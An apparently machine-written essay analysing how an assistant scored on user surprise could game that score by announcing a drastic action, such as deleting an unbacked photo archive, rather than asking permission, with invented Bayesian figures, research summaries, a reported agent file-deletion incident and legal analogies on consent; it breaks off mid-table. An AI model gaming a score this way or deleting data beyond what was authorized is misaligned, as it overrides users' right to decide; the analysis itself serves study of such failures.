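# Announcing drastic actions in advance: how an AI assistant can stop surprising its user without getting permission

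## The rule that an assistant should not surprise its user

An AI assistant is a computer program that takes instructions in ordinary language and acts on the user's behalf, for example by booking tables, sending emails, or editing and deleting files. Most of these actions need no supervision, but the user would have stopped a few of them if given the chance. Designers therefore need a standard for what an assistant may do without further instruction, and several have proposed, in different words, that it should not surprise its user. An assistant can meet this standard and still take an unwelcome action by announcing it beforehand, because the user then expects the action without having agreed to it.

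*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length paper from Google DeepMind, Google Research and several universities, states the rule carefully. Its second chapter, by Geoff Keeling and colleagues, defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that converses in natural language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in line with what that user expects.

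The last clause contains the rule, which the chapter explains in terms of credences. A credence is the probability that a person gives to something. Any instruction leaves open several strategies for fulfilling it, and the user has some credence that the assistant will choose each one. The assistant should avoid the strategies that the user considers improbable, because carrying one out would surprise the user. The user's expectations therefore constrain the assistant as well as the instructions do.

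Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its function, meaning what its designers intend it to do, so an assistant that surprises its user is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. They also keep moral terms out of the definition so that people who reasonably disagree about the ethics of assistants can all use it. As a result, the rule refers to what the user expects and leaves out what the user has a right to decide.

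To "expect" something can mean to demand it or to predict it. Parents may expect their son home by ten, in the sense of a demand, while predicting that he will turn up at eleven. Gabriel and colleagues write of credences, so they mean prediction. Their chapter also touches on demands, noting that the norms an assistant follows may shift as users form preferences about what assistants should and should not do. But their test is whether the user thinks a strategy improbable, so an action the user hates can pass if the user thought it very probable.

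### What the rule is for

Suppose a user whose laptop is nearly full tells an assistant to free up some disk space. The assistant finds temporary files, old installers and a very large archive of family photographs that has no backup. Deleting the archive would free more space than deleting the temporary files and installers combined. It would also be a drastic action, meaning an action with large or hard-to-reverse effects that the user did not ask for. The instruction does not rule it out, because keeping the photographs seemed too obvious for the user to mention.

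An assistant that followed only the instruction would have grounds to delete the archive. Gabriel and colleagues also require "bounded autonomy", under which an assistant plans freely within the user's goals and sets none of its own. This does not obviously protect the photographs either, since freeing space is the user's goal. But the user thinks the assistant is very unlikely to delete the archive, so an assistant that follows the rule against surprises leaves it alone.

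*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests how well AI models fill such gaps. Its illustration is nearly the same request, an instruction to delete old documents to free up space, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter think implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups. They built 205 scenarios with unstated requirements, in a simulated phone environment where an agent could discover each requirement by looking around. Of the 16 models tested, the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. On the 56 scenarios about irreversible harm, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed half. Everyday requests are probably easier, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and the agents couldn't ask the user anything. Stronger models have also appeared since.

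*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks with and without stated limits on what they might do. The 48 tasks were practical computer jobs such as setting directory permissions, and a limit might forbid the agent to open a particular credential store. Five models, each running in four software frameworks, kept to the limits in 98.7% of runs when they had the full specification. When the limits were unstated, the agents finished the work about as often (77.5% of runs against 77.0%), but they kept to the limits in only 4.7% of runs and seldom asked the user questions. Some of the missing limits were probably impossible to guess, so the 4.7% is a poor measure of how well agents infer what users expect. It does show how much the agents relied on written limits, which a request like "free up some disk space" doesn't include.

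A real case in February 2026 resembled the photo archive example. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, let Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on the files on a user's computer, organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, which relays his posts, the agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs through the command line, so none went to the trash. Apple's support staff helped him recover them from iCloud. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the case as an allegation, and Davidov himself said the agent deleted the photographs by accident while renaming things. An agent cannot announce a deletion it does not intend. In the disk-space example, however, the assistant has worked out that deletion is the most effective way to do what the user asked, and it has time to write to the user first.

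Companies that build assistants have adopted versions of the rule. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to fill in missing details themselves when they act for a user, while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, requires the user and the assistant to share a clear understanding of what the assistant may do, to prevent harmful surprises. It lists deleting files among the side effects.

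The wish for an AI that doesn't surprise its user is older than present-day assistants. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed what he would like AI systems to help him do. One entry was to "remain informed about the AI's behavior and avoid unpleasant surprises". He listed remaining in effective control of his resources as a separate entry, along with correcting his own mistakes in building the AI.

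### Telling the user and asking the user

An assistant that is about to do something unexpected can contact the user first. Any message it sends the user before acting is a check-in. In an announcement, such as "I am going to delete the photo archive to free up space," the assistant states what it will do, and the action does not depend on the user's answer. In a request, such as "May I delete the photo archive? It has no backup," the assistant asks for a decision, waits for the answer, and abides by it. If the deletion starts before the user can reply, the message was an announcement, even if it was phrased as a question. A message saying that the assistant will delete the archive in ten minutes unless the user objects falls between the two, and how to classify it depends on whether silence counts as permission.

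Either kind of message gives the user information. Disclosure means telling a person what someone will do. Authorization means permission for a particular action, given by a person with the right to decide. An assistant can disclose its plans on its own, but it needs the user to authorize them. The actions that an authorization covers are its scope, and an assistant overreaches when it acts outside that scope. The instruction to free up disk space authorizes some actions, such as emptying the trash. Its exact scope is unclear, but the user would not take it to include deleting the photo archive.

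Gabriel and colleagues recommend that an assistant check in before any action the user may not expect, for two reasons. First, a check-in manages the user's expectations about novel strategies. The assistant may find a better method than the user had thought of, and it can be creative in this way if it tells the user beforehand what to expect. Second, in a task with many stages, a check-in at each key decision point lets the user steer the assistant back on course.

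Asking for permission prevents surprise and gives the user a chance to steer, whereas an announcement can prevent surprise without giving the user that chance. Once the user has read that the assistant is going to delete the archive, they expect the deletion and no longer regard it as an improbable strategy. If the assistant then deletes the archive at once, the user has no time to object or change the plan.

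The check-in passage does not require the assistant to wait for an answer, though waiting was very likely taken for granted. In its example of a restaurant booking, the assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, searches, checks in about the options and only then books. The natural reading is that it waits for the user to choose. But as worded, the rule only requires the assistant to manage expectations and avoid surprise, so a deletion announced in advance complies with it.

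OpenAI says that when a task needs something outside the agreed scope, the assistant should notify the user and also seek approval, even if the extra step seems to be in the user's best interest. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant sets out the dates and a $4,000 budget, then asks whether to start booking.

### Expected actions and wanted actions

Whether the user expects an action and whether the user wants it are separate questions. The disk-space request supplies a case for each combination.

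| | The user expects it | The user does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user wants it** | The assistant empties the trash and clears the temporary files. | The assistant finds and removes a second copy of a film collection, which the user had forgotten making. |
| **The user does not want it** | The assistant announces that it will delete the photo archive, then deletes it. | The assistant deletes the photo archive without a word. |

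People expect a helper to do the sort of thing they would want, so unless the assistant has changed the user's expectations, a strategy that the user thinks improbable is usually one that the user would mind. This correlation makes the rule useful. An assistant has no direct access to the user's wishes, but it can make a fair guess at the user's expectations, and that guess is usually a good enough guide to the wishes too. The drawback is that, without check-ins, a strictly unsurprising assistant would have to leave the forgotten film collection on the disk.

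The correlation between what a user expects and what the user wants depends on where the expectations come from. Expectations based on experience with computers or common sense about photographs are decent evidence of what the user wants. A message from the assistant about its own plans is not, because it changes what the user expects without changing what the user wants. In the table, the message moves the archive one column to the left but leaves it in the bottom row.

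Christiano wrote of "unpleasant" surprises, and OpenAI writes of "bad surprises", by which it means unexpected and lasting negative outcomes that the user might not have intended to allow. Both phrases describe the silent deletion more precisely than the 2024 rule does, because they exclude the forgotten film collection. Neither covers the announced deletion, which is unpleasant but not a surprise. OpenAI has to rely on its demand for approval to object to that deletion, and Christiano has to rely on his wish to stay in control.

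### When the rule becomes a score

None of this shows that Gabriel and colleagues made a mistake. They write that assistants ought "largely" to act in line with expectations, and they add in a footnote that the interests of society and of developers matter too. They were defining a class of systems for ethical discussion, and they don't propose anywhere in the chapter that an assistant be trained only to avoid surprising its user. A sensible person who applied their rule would see that warning someone of a loss is different from having their permission to cause it.

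The rule causes problems when someone turns it into a number. A surprise score is a penalty that grows as the assistant's action becomes less expected for the user. A developer might use one to train an assistant or to rank two assistants. Neither process involves common-sense judgment, so anything that lowers the penalty counts as an improvement.

Robotics researchers had scores of this sort well before 2024. In explicable planning, which *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sets out formally, a robot minimises a weighted sum of the effort a plan takes and its distance from the plan the human expects. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) covers this method and an alternative, in which the robot keeps the plan it prefers and explains it by giving the human information about itself until the human's understanding of the robot fits the plan. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention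 Robots* (2025) applies the alternative to household robots, which are to explain an action when it would surprise the person watching. A robot that starts with an empty list of expected actions explains every action the first time it occurs.

When a robot takes an odd route to the kitchen, explaining the route works well, because the person's only complaint is that they do not understand it. But the owner of the photo archive may fully understand the plan and still object to it.

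A developer who wants a score also needs a source for the user's expectations, which can be either demands or beliefs about what the assistant will do. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to predict ten expectations a user is likely to have about how a model should respond, ranked by importance to the user. These are closer to demands than to beliefs. A score built on them could still penalise deleting the archive after an announcement, because the user's demands have not changed, whereas a score built on the user's beliefs after the announcement would not.

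Gabriel and colleagues distinguish a system that malfunctions, because it fails at its intended function, from one that functions improperly, because it achieves that function through a mechanism nobody intended. An assistant that silently deletes the archive malfunctions. The second result is a case of improper functioning, because an assistant that announces the deletion and then goes ahead acts in line with the user's expectations, and so improves its surprise score, in a way the rule's writers surely did not intend.

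## How an announcement lowers the surprise score

A surprise score measures how unexpected an action is, usually by its surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the user's credence in the action, in bits. An action that the user considers certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the credence adds one bit. A credence of one half therefore gives 1 bit, and one in a thousand gives about 10. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) calls this formula Shannon surprise. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a paper on how artificial agents can model other minds, calls it arguably the simplest measure for an observer who has probabilities for another agent's actions.

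### The photo archive in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The user who asked for more disk space has a credence of 0.002 that the assistant will delete the photo archive, so the deletion has a surprisal of 8.97 bits. The assistant gains 5 points for the space the deletion frees and loses 1 point for each bit of surprisal. If it deletes the archive without announcing it, it scores 5 − 8.97 = −3.97.

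The assistant could also clear only the trash and the temporary files. That frees less space and earns 2 points, but the user gives it a credence of 0.8, so the surprise penalty is only 0.32 bits and the score is 1.68. Of these two options, the right one has the higher score.

Now the assistant first writes, "I am going to delete the photo archive to free up space." How far this moves the user depends on how much more often the assistant sends such a message when it is going to delete the archive than when it is not. Say that it sends the message 90% of the time in the first case and 0.01% of the time in the second. Bayes' rule, which tells a person how to revise a credence on new evidence, compares the two ways in which the message could have come about:

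- The assistant sends the message and will delete the archive: 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018.
- The assistant sends the message and will not delete the archive: 0.998 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001.

The new credence is the first figure divided by the sum of both, 0.0018 / 0.0019, or 0.947. The surprisal of the deletion drops to 0.08 bits, and the one-sentence announcement raises the assistant's score by 8.89 points to +4.92. The deletion now scores higher than the harmless clean-up, although the user has lost the same photographs as before.

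The announcement also lowers the score for backing out. The user's credence that the archive will survive is now 0.053, so any course of action that spares it carries at least 4.25 bits of surprise. The harmless clean-up would have scored 1.68 points a minute earlier, but now scores at most −2.25 unless the assistant sends another message to reset the user's expectations.

A developer might prefer a threshold to a running penalty, such as a rule that the assistant may take no action to which the user gives a credence below 5%. The silent deletion fails this test at 0.2%, and the announced deletion passes at 94.7%. The threshold is easier to get around than the penalty, because even a hint can lift the credence above 5%. The assistant only has to send a message that is 27 times as frequent before a deletion as otherwise, and the ratio for the plain announcement is 9,000.

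Changing the measure of surprise doesn't help either. *Satisficing Mentalizing* points out that surprisal penalises an action merely for having many equally likely alternatives. An assistant that picks one of sixteen equally sensible folder names scores 4 bits, though nobody is surprised. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) similarly says that the formula captures statistical rarity rather than what people find surprising, and describes a variant that subtracts the surprisal of the most likely outcome. With that variant, the folder name scores 0 bits and the silent deletion still scores 8.64. But the announced deletion also scores 0, because the announcement makes it the assistant's most likely action.

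### From the message to the score

The penalty depends on what the user expects, and the message changes that expectation. But the deletion destroys the photographs whether or not the user expects it, so the assistant can improve its score without making the user any better off.

Gabriel and colleagues expect check-ins to keep an assistant's creativity within the strategies that the user expects. But an assistant can change what the user expects by announcing an action in advance, so this limit doesn't restrain the assistant.

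A score measures surprise against a set of credences called its baseline expectation. In the example, the developer reads this baseline after the announcement has arrived. One possible fix is to read it before the announcement.

An exploit is a way to raise a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. This one works only if the user believes the message, sending it carries no penalty, and no veto binds the assistant.

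Suppose the user has learned not to believe such messages, because the assistant also sends them 45% of the time when it leaves the archive alone. The announcement then only doubles the credence, to 0.004, and the deletion scores −2.97, so the assistant gains almost nothing by announcing it.

Penalizing the message also works if the penalty is large enough. With a flat penalty of less than 3.24 points, the announced deletion still scores higher than the harmless clean-up. A more principled penalty treats the message as an action with its own surprisal. Before the message arrives, the user gives a credence of only 0.0019 to receiving it, so its surprisal is 9.04 bits. Adding the 0.08 bits for the deletion brings the total to 9.12 bits and the score to −4.12. The announcement has then moved the surprise from the deletion to the message without reducing it. *Satisficing Mentalizing* notes more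 generally that an observer's accumulated surprise never goes down as more actions come in, because no action has negative surprise. Unfortunately, the same penalty would discourage the assistant from asking permission, because a user who isn't thinking about the photo archive expects a question about it no more than an announcement.

Under a binding veto, the assistant's message becomes a request. If the user refuses, the assistant clears the temporary files and earns about 2 points. If the user agrees, it deletes the archive and earns about 5. The announcement no longer gives the assistant an advantage, because it can't delete the archive against the user's wishes.

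An assistant that can either announce an action or ask permission will usually score higher by announcing. If the user would agree with probability p, a request scores about 2 + 3p points on average, while an announcement scores 4.92. Asking therefore scores higher only when the user is more than 97% likely to say yes, and so there is hardly any need to ask.

### Which announcements pay

Announcements differ in what they say, when they arrive and how easy they are to notice. The table applies the same invented scoring to several versions.

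| Message about the deletion | User's credence in the deletion | Score if the assistant deletes | User's chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | −3.97 | None |
| Specific, read an hour before | 0.947 | +4.92 | An hour |
| Specific, read seconds before | 0.947 | +4.92 | Almost none |
| General, read an hour before | 0.006 | −2.39 | An hour, but nothing definite to object to |
| Specific, in a log that one user in five reads | 0.947 for readers, 0.002 for the rest | −2.19 on average | Readers only |

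The general message might be "I am going to remove some large files." The assistant would send this before deleting the archive, but also, say, 30% of the time before deleting old installers, so it tells the user little about whether the photographs are at risk. Here the score does help the user, because the assistant scores better if it names the archive, and a user who knows the archive is at risk knows what to object to.

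The timing of the announcement makes no difference to the score if the assistant ignores objections. It does matter if the assistant is better behaved and, though it doesn't wait for an answer, stops when an objection arrives in time. Suppose nine out of ten users would object if they had an hour. An early announcement then earns about 2.3 points on average, because the assistant usually ends up doing the harmless clean-up instead, while an announcement seconds before the deletion still earns 4.92. An assistant that is willing to stop therefore has a reason to announce late.

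Whether burying the message works depends on how the developer finds out what the user expects. If the developer asks real users, a line in a log that few people read does little good, as the last row shows. But it is cheaper to have a language model read the whole conversation, including the log, and estimate what the user would expect by the end of it. This method will put every user's credence at 0.947 and award 4.92 points, although four out of five users are as surprised as they would be with no message.

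### Ratings of surprise

A developer could avoid credences and ask users afterwards how surprised they were. Two experiments suggest that such ratings also shift when the event stays the same. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, gave students short stories with odd endings. In one, a woman dries herself off after a swim and notices that her skin has turned red in one version and turquoise in the other. After each story, one group wrote down the first explanation they could think of, and the other answered two simple comprehension questions. Everyone then rated their surprise from 1 to 7.

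In the first experiment, with 39 students in the analysis and nine stories each, students who had written explanations gave an average rating of 4.40, compared with 5.27 for the others (p = 0.003). In the second, 56 students were asked to imagine being the character in the story, and the corresponding averages were 5.09 and 5.56 (p = 0.036). Familiar endings, such as the sunburn, also got much lower ratings than strange ones, with a difference of 1.81 points in the first experiment and 1.70 in the second.

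These results support the exploit only indirectly. The students made up their own explanations after reading the ending. Nobody announced anything to them beforehand, and nobody lost anything. Explaining also had only a modest effect, which was smaller in the second experiment than in the first, and an average of 5.09 out of 7 is still a good deal of surprise. The experiments do show that a surprise rating depends partly on what a person is doing when they give it.

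Foster and Keane think that surprise depends more on how hard an event is to explain than on its subjective probability. If they are right, a score built on ratings has another weakness. An assistant could delete the archive without warning and then prompt the user to think about why it did so, and the rating might fall after the photographs were already gone.

Their paper also has an example closer to the announced deletion. A man comes home to find his walls a different colour. He is hardly surprised if he hired decorators that morning. If his wife and friends have been smirking for weeks, he is less surprised than he might be, because he can put it down to a prank. Both the hiring and the smirks make the new walls easier to explain, but he agreed to the change only if he hired the decorators.

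### How training could produce the habit

An assistant can exploit the surprise score by announcing an unwanted deletion, even if it isn't trying to manipulate its user. Every announcement can be true, and the assistant need not know why announcing helps.

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model act many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Suppose that early in training the assistant sometimes deletes an archive, and sometimes announces the deletion first, as a lot of software does. The announced deletions score 8.89 points more than the unannounced ones, so training makes announcements more frequent. They also score 3.24 points more than the harmless clean-up, so training makes deletions more frequent too. A developer who introduced the score to prevent drastic actions could end up with an assistant that takes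 more of them.

The score even rewards honesty. An assistant that announces a deletion and doesn't carry it out is penalised for the surprise, and users become less likely to believe its next announcement. Once users have learned that announcements are reliable, they take silence as a sign that the archive is safe. In the example, their credence in an unannounced deletion falls to 0.0002, which raises the surprisal of a silent deletion to 12.3 bits. The more truthful the assistant has been, the more each announcement lowers its score. Because its announcements are true, a developer who audited its messages for falsehoods would find none.

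Gabriel and colleagues describe a similar failure in scoring text for hate speech. The scoring model may learn that words for social groups are usually a sign of hate speech. A language model trained against this score could then avoid those words while still producing hate speech. In both cases, training removes what the score detects without removing the harm.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, argue that any machine that models a person's mind can end up manipulating that person, even without malice or a mistake about what the person values. They asked 147 people to imagine a search-and-rescue team in which one member misleads another for the sake of the mission, for example by reporting that an area has already been searched. Respondents split into two camps on whether this was acceptable. They were much more lenient about an explanation that was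 accurate but had played no part in the speaker's actual reasoning, which only 15% opposed when both teammates were human. Nobody in that scenario stood to lose anything from the explanation, so the figure does not mean that people would accept an announced deletion. It may mean that people are mainly wary of false statements, in which case a true announcement would arouse little suspicion.

The exploit follows from how the surprise score is calculated, but a limited search found no experiment in which an assistant trained on user surprise learned to announce its drastic actions. The nearest working system is the planner in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, which chooses its messages and its other actions together so that the plan works both in the robot's model of the task and in the human's model once the human has received the messages. However, its designers built the messages in, and the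 planner did not learn to send them from a score. Whether training would produce this habit depends on what else the developer rewards. For instance, a penalty for user complaints would discourage it.

### The case for changing what people expect

Planning researchers reasonably reply that a machine should often change what people expect of it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot and a human who have different models of the same task. A model here consists of the facts at the start, the goal, and the available actions with their costs, requirements and effects. The robot finds the lowest-cost plan in its own model. If a different plan has the lowest cost in the human's model, the robot's choice looks wrong to the human. The robot can keep its plan and correct the human's model until that plan has the lowest cost there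 too, instead of switching to a more explicable one. Chakraborti and colleagues call this model reconciliation.

Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A human who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, and sees no reason for the tucking. The plan looks sensible once the human learns one fact, that the robot cannot move unless its arm is tucked. It would be unreasonable to penalize the robot for tucking its arm, and worse to make it drive with its arm out because the human expected that.

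Meeting expectations can also make a plan less efficient. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that minimises the number of corrections plus a weight times the extra cost of the plan. If the weight is zero, the robot does what needs the least explaining, and as the weight grows, it explains more and acts more efficiently. They tested it on a robot exploring a damaged building for a commander outside. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the plans the commander would have expected had an average cost of 16. Twenty-seven people then played the commander. They asked for fewer explanations when the robot did what they expected, but still asked about a third of the time. Unlike the score in the photo example, the sum this planner minimises increases with each message, but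 the increase depends on the message's length, and neither term in the sum represents an objection from the human.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* says that if a robot can explain itself, a plan's score for matching the human's expectations is "only limited by the agent's ability to effectively explain it". The book presents this as an advantage, since there may be no available plan that the human would have expected. But it is a weakness in a surprise score meant to protect a photo archive, because an assistant can lower the score by announcing a drastic action without getting permission for it.

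Lowering the surprise score with an announcement can be an advantage or a weakness, depending on what the human has got wrong. In the rescue example in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, the commander's map predates the disaster and shows a passage as clear that is now blocked. The commander also wrongly believes that fire has closed another passage. The commander and the robot share the goal of getting the robot to a certain point quickly. With an accurate map, the commander would have chosen the robot's route, so when the robot corrects the map, it removes both the surprise and the disagreement.

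The owner of the photo archive knows that the photographs are there and wants to keep them, and is wrong only about what the assistant will do. Model reconciliation does not separate this error from a mistake about the situation, because a correction may also change the goal the user attributes to the assistant. An assistant whose only goal was to free as much space as possible could truthfully tell the user that keeping the photographs was not part of that goal. Deletion would then be the best plan in the user's corrected model, and the reconciliation would be complete. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's real model, and they warn that a planner without this requirement could deceive people. The assistant's announcement meets the requirement because it is true.

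One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the user is clearing the disk alone. "That folder is a second copy, and the original is on your external drive" would still help the user decide what to delete. "I am going to delete that folder" would not, because it is about the assistant rather than the files. Both messages lower the user's surprise, but only the first removes a reason to object.

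Many real messages do both, and a true fact about the task can mislead by what it leaves out. The 2017 algorithm searches for the shortest set of corrections that makes the plan look best, but Chakraborti and colleagues show that a further true correction can undo the effect. If a human learns that the Fetch must tuck its arm, and later that it must also crouch, the same plan will look wrong again, because the human doesn't know that tucking makes it crouch. They therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid no matter how many of the remaining differences the human learns about. An assistant giving a short explanation for deleting the archive might say that it is the largest item on the disk and omit that it has no backup. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that minimal explanations can amount to lying by omission, since they may rely on the human's false beliefs.

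This research gives the human some room to push back. In the 2017 paper, a person who receives an explanation may accept it or negotiate, for instance to have the robot's model changed instead, but the paper leaves the negotiation itself to others. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) goes further by letting the human question a plan by comparing it with an alternative. The question adds a constraint that the planner has to respect. The owner of the archive could ask why the assistant doesn't free the space without touching the photographs, and get back a plan that leaves them alone.

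Sreedharan also worked on the 2017 paper, but in *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) use people's beliefs about an AI agent to define when its designers have given it the wrong objective. A developer using model reconciliation, seeing the user's credence of 0.002 in the deletion, would ask what the user had failed to understand. Under Mechergui and Sreedharan's approach, the developer would first ask whether the objective that favored deleting the photographs was wrong.

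## Why being told is not agreeing

After the assistant announces that it will delete the photo archive, the owner expects the deletion but still demands that the assistant leave the archive alone.

### Two kinds of expectation

The owner's prediction is a predictive expectation, and the demand is a normative one, a view about what someone may do. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished the two by how people react when an expectation fails. People usually revise a prediction that proves wrong, but keep a rule they think someone has broken and complain. A commuter whose train is late every Monday learns to predict the delay but still thinks the railway should keep to its timetable.

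The announcement leads the user to expect that the assistant will delete the photographs, but it gives them no reason to think the assistant is allowed to. They can correctly predict the deletion and still have every reason to complain about it, and they would be relieved if the assistant left the photographs alone.

An assistant can change what the user is entitled to expect of it, but only in the user's favor. Promising not to touch the photographs gives the user a further reason to complain if the assistant deletes them. The assistant can't release itself from that promise, or from the user's claim to the photographs, by sending another message, because only the user can release it.

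Authorization is therefore something the user does. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies the categories of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to robots. It quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, who observed that consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party. The host gives that consent by inviting the guest. If a stranger phones to say that he will be in the dining room at eight, the host expects him, but he is still trespassing when he arrives. Similarly, a surgeon who has described an operation still needs the patient's consent.

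Sarathy and colleagues treat consent as a state of mind, the person's willingness, and treat words and gestures as evidence of it. Others treat consent as an act, such as saying yes. The second view is more useful to an assistant, which can't observe willingness directly. An announcement is not consent on either view, because it is the assistant's act and not the user's act or state of mind.

Sometimes a person may act without another person's consent because the other person would have given it. Sarathy and colleagues call this presumed consent and give the example of pushing a child out of the way of traffic. An assistant that copied the photo archive off a failing disk overnight could similarly argue that the user would have agreed if asked. An announcement would add nothing to that justification. The assistant that plans to delete the archive can't presume consent, because it has good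 reason to think the user would refuse.

### Knowing about a risk and accepting it

Nineteenth-century English judges faced a version of this problem when they had to decide whether workers who knew about a danger had accepted it. The relevant maxim is *volenti non fit injuria*, which Sarathy and colleagues translate as "to a willing person no injury is done". Under it, people who agreed to run a risk can't claim compensation for a resulting injury.

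In *Thomas v Quartermaine* (1887), a man worked in a brewery where a narrow passage ran beside an unfenced, low-rimmed vat of scalding liquid. He was pulling at a stuck board when it suddenly came loose, and he fell backwards into the vat. He had long known the vat was there. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen pointed out that the maxim *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to a willing person") refers to a person who is willing (*volenti*), not one who knows (*scienti*). The man's knowledge alone was therefore not a complete defense for his employer.

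The injured man still lost, by two judges to one. Bowen thought that a worker's knowledge of a danger could sometimes leave only one inference, that he had chosen to run the risk, and he thought this was such a case. Employers could find this reassuring, since almost anyone who stays in a dangerous job knows something about its dangers.

*Smith v Baker* (1891) made it much harder to infer agreement from knowledge. A man was drilling rock in a railway cutting while a crane swung stones over his head, and one fell and injured him. He had worked there for months and knew that the stones might fall. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in his favor, holding that a worker who stays in a job with full knowledge of a danger has not necessarily agreed to bear the risk, and that whether he agreed is a question of fact. Lord Halsbury would have required proof that the man consented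 both to the particular thing that created the risk and to bearing the risk himself.

Like the driller, a user who has read an announcement knows what may happen to them, and someone else wants to treat this knowledge as agreement. If knowing about a risk doesn't amount to accepting it, knowing about a planned deletion doesn't amount to agreeing to it. The user's case is stronger, because the driller faced only a chance of an accident, whereas the assistant intends to delete the photographs.

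These cases were about compensation after an injury, and a developer writing a standard for assistants does not have to follow them. They are useful because the judges had to answer the employers' reasonable argument that a worker who sees a danger and carries on gives some evidence of accepting it. That evidence was not enough, since someone may carry on because they need the wage or had no chance to do anything else. Similarly, a user who keeps working after an announcement may not have had time to reply.

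### Announcing surveillance

The closest precedent for the announcement exploit comes from American search law. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents attached a listening device to a public phone booth, courts have asked whether the government intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". A court first asks whether the person actually expected privacy, and then whether society is prepared to regard that expectation as reasonable.

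In *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment* (1974), the law professor Anthony Amsterdam argued that if the amendment protected only the privacy people actually expect, a government could remove that protection by announcing surveillance. People who knew that officials were listening to their calls would stop expecting privacy, and officials could then claim that listening was not a search.

Five years later, the objection came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A robbery victim had been getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. The telephone company, at the request of police who had no warrant, recorded the numbers a suspect dialed from his home, and one of them was hers. The Court held that this was not a search. It doubted that people expect the numbers they dial to stay private, since they know the company can record them, and added that such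 an expectation would not be reasonable anyway.

In the fifth footnote, the majority imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The majority wrote that expectations "conditioned" in this way could play no meaningful role in deciding how far the Fourth Amendment protects people, and that "a normative inquiry would be proper" instead. A court would have to ask what privacy people are entitled to, regardless of what they have come to expect.

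Each step has a counterpart in the photo archive example.

| Search law | Surprise score |
|---|---|
| The police need a warrant to intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. | The assistant loses points for acting against the user's expectations. |
| The government announces that it will enter homes without warrants. | The assistant announces that it will delete the photo archive. |
| People stop expecting privacy at home. | The user's credence in the deletion rises from 0.002 to 0.947. |
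| Judged by people's actual expectations, entering a home is no longer a search. | The surprisal of the deletion falls from 8.97 bits to 0.08. |
| A court disregards the conditioned expectations and asks what people are entitled to. | A developer would have to disregard the effect of the announcement and ask what the user authorized. |

The footnote gives developers a reason to disregard some expectations, but it doesn't specify which ones. Justice Thurgood Marshall complained about this in his dissent. He cited Amsterdam and gave his own example, in which officials announce that they will monitor random samples of letters and phone conversations. He wrote that the majority had not explained when a normative inquiry was necessary or why this case did not call for one. His complaint was fair, because the majority had itself relied on notices. It mentioned that most phone books had a page headed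 "Consumer Information", which said that the company could help trace unwelcome calls. Few subscribers can have thought of the police when they read that page. The page resembles the log in the earlier example, which only one user in five reads.

Marshall also objected to the majority's claim that the suspect had "assumed the risk" that the company would pass on the numbers. He argued that assuming a risk implies some choice, and people who need a telephone have no realistic alternative. The House of Lords had raised a similar concern in the driller's case. Marshall thought the question was which risks a person should have to accept in a free society.

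The surprise score is easier to defeat than the American test. Even if an announcement changes what people actually expect, a court can still ask whether their former expectation was reasonable. The score has no such second step. American courts also apply a separate test based on property. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) argues that the property test depends on physical intrusion, so an officer who walked into a house after the television announcement would still be carrying out a search. No similar test applies when an assistant scored only on surprise deletes a file.

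### How far announcements change expectations

Amsterdam's objection depends on people adjusting their expectations to what the authorities tell them. Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), tested whether a prominent court ruling changes people's expectations. They chose *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held in June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision was unanimous and surprising, and two of the three big television networks led their evening news with it.

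A survey firm recruited four samples of American adults, one before the ruling and three after. Participants imagined an arrest and considered eight ways of searching the arrested person's phone, from looking at the start-up screen to reading emails, along with eight physical searches. For each search, they answered an expectation question, whether the arrested person would reasonably expect the police to do it, and a warrant question, whether the police could do it without a warrant. The table gives the averages for the phone searches. A higher expectation score means that people expected more privacy.

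| When | Participants | Expectation score (1 to 5) | Searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
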